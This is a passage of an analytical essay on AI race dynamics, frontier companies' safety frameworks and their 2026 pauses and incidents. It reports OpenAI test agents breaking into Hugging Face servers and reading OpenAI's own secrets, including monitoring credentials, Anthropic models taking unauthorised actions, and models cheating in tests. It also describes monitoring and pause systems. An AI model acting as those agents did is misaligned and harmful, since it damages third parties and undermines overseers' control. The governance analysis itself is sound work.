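| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Less hostility between teams makes it safer, and so does a higher μ, because skipping precautions then helps a team less relative to skill. The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to skip precautions.

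When everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *h*, up to a maximum of 1. An engineer who joins the leader therefore lets it be more careful, while an equally good engineer who joins the runner-up narrows the lead and makes the leader less careful. In this model, the second engineer could do harm before the runner-up ever took the lead, even if it is a responsible company with a positive *m*.

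The model has no binding promises, but one can easily be added to the no-information case in the table's top row. If one of the two teams commits to total safety and the other believes it, the other team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, up from 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. The committed team wins a third of the time instead of half, but it still does better overall because its wins never end in disaster.

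All of this depends on the rival believing the promise and on a very simple model of the race. The model has one finish line and doesn't represent when anyone reaches it, so it can't measure the harm from arriving early. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, whereas a real company that comes second can still cause one.

### When caution pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask when a company would choose to be careful. They argue that the usual incentives to make safe products, such as customer demand, liability and regulation, are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the victims would be third parties, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

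They then treat caution as a game between two companies. Let *A* be a company's payoff if both are careful, *B* if only it is careful, *C*′ if only its rival is careful, and *D* if neither is. If *p* is the chance it gives to the rival being careful, caution pays when

*p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*′ + (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if only the company is careful, 3 if only the rival is careful (*C*′), and 2 if neither is. The company should then be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If *C*′ rises to 6, carelessness is always the better choice, even if the company is certain that its rival will be careful. Adding a penalty of 3 for carelessness makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

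Askell and colleagues identify five things that encourage caution: trust in the rival, a large shared benefit from caution, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from being careless while others are careful, and a large shared loss if everyone is careless. A published commitment mainly increases trust, and only to the extent that rivals can check it. Close competition discourages caution because overtaking a rival is then easier and worth more.

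They also compare two cases of industry self-regulation. Observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, as more successful than Responsible Care, a programme in the chemicals industry. A likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful penalties. The comparison is consistent with the arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that voluntary AI commitments need a regulator, since the two industries differ in many other ways.

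They acknowledge that real companies can be careful to different degrees, can be careless without meaning to, and often can't tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. They also expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats can lose its rival's cooperation later. Very fast progress would weaken this effect, because the companies might not deal with each other many more times.

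### When a promise needs a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the promises themselves. Two developers race towards a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *v*. If an unsafe developer wins, it has a probability *r* of losing everything it has gained.

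(In this model, *r* is the chance of disaster, not replaceability.) If *v* is 1.5, developers take risks when *r* is below about 33 per cent and act safely when it is above about 78 per cent, and in both cases this is better for them as a group. Between those values, safety would be better for the group, but competition pushes each developer to be unsafe.

The developers can agree in advance to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. This allows five strategies. A developer can:

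- promise and keep its word;
- promise, keep its word and punish a partner who cheats;
- promise and cheat;
- be safe without promising;
- be openly unsafe.

Punishment slows down both the cheat and the punisher. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who copy whichever strategies earn most, and calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

In the lower part of the middle zone, developers who keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate, and safe behaviour becomes more common than with punishment alone. However, if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise and then cheat. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes the cheats, and a smaller penalty again produces less safety in the middle zone.

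The third chance, that a decision survives pressure, matters most for *q*. A promise is more likely to survive when breaking it would be worse for the company than keeping it. Most AI companies' commitments are weaker than the agreements in the model, because a company makes them alone and its rivals have no direct way to slow it down if it cheats. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one possible penalty. California's civil penalties are closer to the version of their model that includes an outside institution.

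Policymakers should not use the model to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. A 30 per cent chance of disaster looks acceptable in the model only because the disaster wipes out the winner's gains and harms nobody else. If the model included everyone else's losses, safety would be the better choice at much lower levels of risk.

### Amodei's race to the top

These models mostly describe a race to the bottom, in which competition erodes safety. Amodei believes competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier succeeds commercially and leads its rivals to adopt its safety practices.

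Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, its practices attract talented people whom its rivals also want, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

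The mechanism is believable, since AI companies compete hard for few people. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries about its accuracy. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so rivals may get a false impression of what matters in recruiting. Rivals also have a reason to copy the practices that applicants can see, which may not be the ones that would hold back a dangerous model.

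The clearest recent test came on September 12, 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow its development of more capable models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

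Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and said it would take that step whatever its rivals did.

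He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes that today's models are strong enough for this, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who accepts this should give *k* a higher value today than in 2023, including for jobs at Anthropic.

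Rivals responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has its own AI division, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and that evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right. Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

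Altman's promise is good evidence that a specific commitment can spread, at least in what companies say. The general endorsements are much weaker evidence, because they were easy to make and didn't say how much anyone would slow down. The industry also faced other pressures. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would look like a bid for regulatory capture.

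President Trump rejected the idea within two days, and Grech noted on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since. The proposal for evaluators survived, though, and by November Amodei had reported that Anthropic was working with them and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

### The cost of staying in front

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In the formula, work that raises *m* usually raises *a* as well.

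In a footnote, Amodei adds that a company can still drive the race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. This concession is important for anyone considering a capabilities job, because if Anthropic could improve its rivals' practices from a close second place, it would need less of the capabilities work that speeds up every developer. Calvin had criticised the company for saying that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that it could have handled that better too.

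The other main objection is that a race to the top won't raise safety standards enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards, though better than others', are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. On this view, the company pushes its rivals to compete both on capability and on safety practices that won't be sufficient when it matters. Even a perfectly kept promise would then have a small *e*. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that good engineering and moderate caution can solve the remaining problems will set *e* much higher.

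A third critic, So8res (2026), is unsure in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that a company making this argument takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, a company's work on laws and agreements to slow everyone down counts for more than the safety of its own models.

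The length of a lead also limits what the leader can do with it. CA23 believes that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment research, then continue. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei sees a similar limit between countries, where Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China. A developer with a three-week lead that pauses as promised gains only three weeks of safety work before a rival passes it, unless the rival has also agreed to wait.

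## Reading what a commitment binds and who can change it

Finding out what a company still promises can take some work, because frameworks mix what the company must do with what it hopes to do, and companies revise them often. Anthropic brought into force five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

Six questions lead a reader to the sentences that matter:

1. What triggers the commitment?
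2. What must the company then do?
3. Does this apply to training and internal use, or only to release?
4. Who decides?
5. Who can change the text, and how much notice must they give?
6. Which clauses let the company out?

### What triggers a commitment

Ideally, two people with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity comes fairly close. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes this level as a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. People could argue about "many" and "well-protected", but they would know roughly what to test. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

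Anthropic has had more trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, a year at double speed would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

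The July revision made clear that the threshold is reached only if overall progress speeds up. Suppose a shortage of chips and ideas would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research brought it back to normal. AI would then be doubling the pace, yet the company would not have reached the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might continue steadily and not run away. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but an engineer hired to automate research could have a very large effect before the company reached the threshold.

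### What the company must do, and when

A precise trigger is worth little if nothing costly follows. When Anthropic crosses its automated research threshold, it plans to:

- pursue ambitious research into security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and search them for problems;
- test its models' alignment systematically;
- get better than its outside bug hunters at breaking its own safeguards;
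- publish what it finds, subject to review by at least one outside party.

These are substantial measures, but the list doesn't include a halt.

Whether a duty covers internal use matters greatly for capabilities work, because staff usually use a new model before customers do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. A framework that covered only release would have required nothing of OpenAI at that point.

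Anthropic's public risk reports cover every released model and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model meets this risk threshold, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learned anything about its risks.

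### Telling a duty from a hope

Anthropic writes that it will "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". This sentence binds the company, since anyone can check whether it has complied. Elsewhere, it writes "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce AI risk. This is an aspiration, since Anthropic could sincerely expect to lead and still fall behind every rival.

The word "will" doesn't always create a firm duty. Anthropic says it will either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a risk report or track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. But it can weaken a safeguard and still comply, as long as it reports the change afterwards.

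The table applies the six questions to Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
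| Action | Planned safeguards and public risk reports; a duty to delay only in certain situations involving rivals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Training and internal use | Reports cover the riskiest internal models; the conditional duty to delay covers development too | Covered at Critical |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
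| Who amends | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; no notice period | OpenAI; it must publicly acknowledge any adjustment made because of a rival |
| Main way out | No duty to delay without evidence about rivals | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust normally hear about a risk decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. They must approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic has to publish any change to the policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

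Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

OpenAI also announced a new monitoring system, which requires roughly 20 per cent more computing power. According to Constantin, it is now mandatory during reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as one called Sol. A reader who looked only at the April 2025 framework would miss this requirement, but OpenAI could presumably drop it more easily than one written into the framework.

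Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) lists the areas they cover as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, machine learning research and deceptive alignment (a model actively working to undermine human oversight). Karnofsky pointed out that the first version of DeepMind's framework left safeguards to case-by-case decisions. A threshold may be very specific while the required response stays open, so the required responses seem a good place to start reading the current version.

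### How Anthropic gave up its promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Before 2026, Anthropic's commitment didn't depend on what its rivals did.

By early 2026, it was becoming harder to tell when the stricter parts of that policy applied. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On February 24, it replaced the whole policy with version 3. The company therefore rewrote its rules as one of its thresholds was getting close, though the timing doesn't prove a motive.

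Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The company that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. In terms of the game from Askell and colleagues, Anthropic is in effect arguing that being careful alone (payoff *B*) can be bad for everyone, not only for the careful company.

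This argument is partly right, but it assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Its other reason was that it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. It now prefers to specify claims a developer should be able to argue convincingly, such as that a small team couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. The company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes such an argument good enough.

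Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding. At the automated research threshold, for example, they include safeguards that would stop even a malicious chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

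### Reports, dated goals and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promise with one to provide more information about its risks and plans. Each risk report must set out the threats, the evidence about the models and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the company thinks AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies proceeding by pointing to its rivals, it must also explain the comparison and say what it has done to encourage regulation.

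The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, builds an argument from eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways the argument might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. This gives critics much more to examine than a pass-or-fail announcement would. But the policy sets no level of reported risk at which Anthropic would automatically have to stop.

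The dated goals appear in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company reports that it finished on October 6. Another goal is to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

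Anthropic states that these goals are "not hard commitments". It can change them, though it says it will strive not to lower one merely because it can't achieve it. A goal with a deadline makes failure visible, but it also gives the company a reason to choose goals it expects to reach. Meeting them therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safety work is keeping up with capabilities.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model, one past the automated research threshold, and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, although an April amendment lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review at other times. The amendment also lets the Trust approve the reviewers. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and the company asks them to publish their comments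 within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with a decision, but the policy gives them no power to block it.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix keeps a limited form of the old promise that applies only to highly capable models. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary.

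Neither promise covers the situation that motivated the rewrite, in which at least one competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it can't tell how advanced or careful its rivals are, which is likely to be common among secretive companies. If CA23 is right that any lead will be shorter than a month, the promise about leading may never apply.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. But it would have that freedom without a policy, so this adds little to *q*.

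The appendix may already matter. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Techkoll article also describes criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activated part may be the one on automated research. If it is, Anthropic's models now count as highly capable, and the promises about competitors apply whenever their other conditions are met.

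### The dispute over version 3

Critics such as Calvin think the loss of the unilateral promise outweighs what replaced it. Publishing a risk doesn't reduce it unless somebody acts on the information, and under version 3 Anthropic still decides whether to act. If a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company could still release it without breaking the policy.

In Anthropic's defense, the old promise was never as firm as many people assumed. Anthropic could always amend it, and warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Better public information could also help governments write rules that apply to all developers. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

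*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a view between these positions. GovAI values the reports and the roadmap but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep.

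I doubt anyone outside the company could settle this, because the answer depends on how likely the company was to keep its old promise.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before facing the situation that would have tested it. If the company would almost certainly have broken the promise under real pressure, it gave up little safety by withdrawing it and described its intentions more accurately. If there was a 40 per cent chance that it would have kept the promise, it gave up a good deal of safety.

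### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same competitive problem in April 2025 by adding an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it would:

- rigorously confirm that the risks in the world had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
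- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause drew immediate criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two problems are that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions, and that the test of overall risk gets easier to pass as the industry gets worse. Once a rival's model gives attackers dangerous help, a second model that gives the same help may add fairly little risk.

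Suppose every company's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and then one company releases a model that blocks only 80 per cent. A company with a clause like OpenAI's could lower its own standard to 85 per cent and still be more protective than that rival. If the others did the same, the least careful developer would have lowered standards across the industry, even though every other company still blocked more requests than it did.

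Still, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix in one respect. OpenAI's requirements stand until the company confirms that a rival has changed the situation, whereas Anthropic must delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards even when nobody knows what competitors are doing, while Anthropic would not have to delay. Anthropic's procedure for relying on rivals' behaviour is stricter, however, because its board and trust must both approve.

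### Separate documents for the law

The framework a regulator can enforce may differ from a developer's best-known one. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

In the complaints that Mowshowitz reprints, Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker document of this kind, and that the document contains nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defends both the separate document and version 3 as necessary for flexibility. This makes some sense, because a company that risks a fine for breaking any commitment in a document has a reason to make fewer ambitious ones. But if Calvin is right about the contents, the law would give little support to Anthropic's promises about the models its own staff use.

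OpenAI has also split its commitments between two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under California's law and the European code of practice, while the Preparedness Framework remains its main account of how it manages the most serious risks. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone relying on a particular promise needs to know which document contains it and whether the other repeats it in the same words.

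### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the texts more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

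Anthropic got the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54 per cent. A company with the median score could thus triple it by copying what its competitors had already written. Governance had the most room for this kind of improvement, with a median of 20 per cent and a combined best of 75 per cent.

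Many of the low marks come from vague wording. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

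The grading also helps show who decides. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, also among the twelve, earned no marks for this. An applicant to one of those four should ask which named person has the job of objecting to a dangerous plan.

These scores are a rough guide to what the texts contain, but a poor one to *q*. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that companies may not do what they write. Some low scores may reflect how young the field is, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for an earlier policy that still contained the promise to stop. Version 3 would probably lose marks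 for dropping that promise and gain some for its risk reports and outside review, so little can be inferred from the old score about the policy now in force.

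## Checking who can stop training, internal use or release

Outsiders can't learn from a framework's text who will invoke it during a large training run. OpenAI's Astra is a good case for following a model through review, because the company published four accounts of its decisions between August 7, 2026, when it first warned about Astra's hacking ability, and September 3, when it released the model.

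### Tests during training

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing a few days of internal tests and experts' views.

Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

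OpenAI's leadership makes the decision at this stage, with advice from an internal safety group. Both depend on capabilities staff, who produce the versions of the model that testers examine and often know best how to get full performance out of them. A team that wanted a low score could hand over an early version, give it poor tools or stop after a few attempts, without faking a result. Nothing suggests that anyone did this with Astra, whose scores were alarmingly high. But readers of a low score should ask which version the testers had, how long they had it and what tools it was given.

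OpenAI also tightened controls when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting to be sure. This is roughly the buffer that Karnofsky recommended.

### The decision on internal use

OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the warning came, and the company paused any internal activity involving the model that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. A significant number of these activities were still on hold eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, so some capabilities teams presumably waited longer.

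OpenAI also changed who can stop an individual run. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

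Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. But in OpenAI's own account, people pause the run, and some of them may belong to the team responsible for it. The rule still helps, because the person on call doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong.

Since August 7, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Before then, its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Whether work was monitored therefore depended partly on how the company classified it, and a capabilities researcher could have escaped scrutiny without hiding anything.

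At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to stop training, internal use or release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently limited a frontier model's internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is some evidence that Anthropic's internal review can delay its own researchers as well as its customers.

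### The risk report

Risk reports usually come too late for outsiders to influence the decisions they explain. Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish its analysis after deciding that an internal model is risky enough to need one. OpenAI publishes its detailed results in a system card at launch. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level and released the model two days later. Outside experts had two days to object and did not yet have the full results.

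Capabilities staff supply some of the evidence for these reports, including estimates of how much a new model speeds up their own work. Those estimates matter for Anthropic's automated research threshold, and staff who expect a high estimate to cause delays have a reason to give a low one. A careful reviewer would compare the estimates with records of how many experiments staff ran and how much computing power they needed to reach a given result.

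### The release decision

Before release, OpenAI's leaders had to consider people misusing Astra and the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

To check for unauthorised actions, staff built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with very hard tasks and tempting ways to cheat. With its usual safeguards off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and released Astra, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

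These are large improvements, but capabilities staff can make such results less informative by training on tasks that resemble the tests. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions. That training is worthwhile, but the score might then overstate how well the model behaves in situations its trainers didn't think of.

### Monitoring after release

After release, software makes most of the decisions to stop a task. OpenAI's classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the system may then ask the user to review the action before continuing. This leaves part of the decision to the user, who probably wants the task finished.

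False alarms also create pressure to loosen safeguards. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce this. Product teams can see customer complaints, but nobody sees the attacks that a looser setting would miss until one succeeds. If a company publishes how often its monitors stop a task and how often they are right to do so, it becomes much harder to loosen them unnoticed.

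### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in its own research environment attacked Hugging Face. This was the year's most serious failure of review, and it happened before any release decision. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Some of these were credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

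According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI later traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack, and blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. After the attack, the company was slow to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that on July 16 Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by autonomous agents. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that it was investigating the same incident.

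The first step in the holding probability failed because nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood the signs of danger in time.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied the same protection to its own research. Its framework didn't clearly require it to, at least for Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical.

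### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model's hacking ability had improved sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The company therefore seems to have had a real reason for caution.

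Anthropic lost months of general sales to the restriction and, by Amodei's account, much of its lead. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, a model of the same class as the restricted one, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, says Anthropic released the model anyway. That summary is a little unfair, because if the purpose of a delay is to build safeguards, we should expect a release once they are ready. A better question for critics is whether those safeguards were good enough.

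### OpenAI's training halt, August 2026

A quick summary of August 2026 might be that OpenAI rated Astra Critical and so halted its largest reinforcement learning run. The actual sequence was messier:

- After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer.
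- On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.
- On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller-scale training and tests to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.
- On August 28, it restarted the large run, having put new safety and security requirements in place.
- On September 1, it announced that Astra had in fact reached the Critical level.

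The attack prompted the first pause, and the concern about Astra was another reason to keep the large run on hold. No outsider appears to have ordered the halt. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI says this came at great cost and delayed its frontier research. The new monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. These are real sacrifices that directly affected capabilities work.

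Staff may also have influenced the decision. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, capabilities staff have some power to stop a run even when no document grants it, provided enough of them are willing to leave.

### Anthropic's pauses, summer and November 2026

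Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, though outsiders learned of it later. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. The company said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (September 1, 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work.

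In mid-August, between the incidents and this disclosure, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its safeguards. Both statements can be true, since the August one was about rising capabilities and the disclosure was about fixing specific weaknesses. But someone relying on the August statement would have had a poor idea of what the company was doing.

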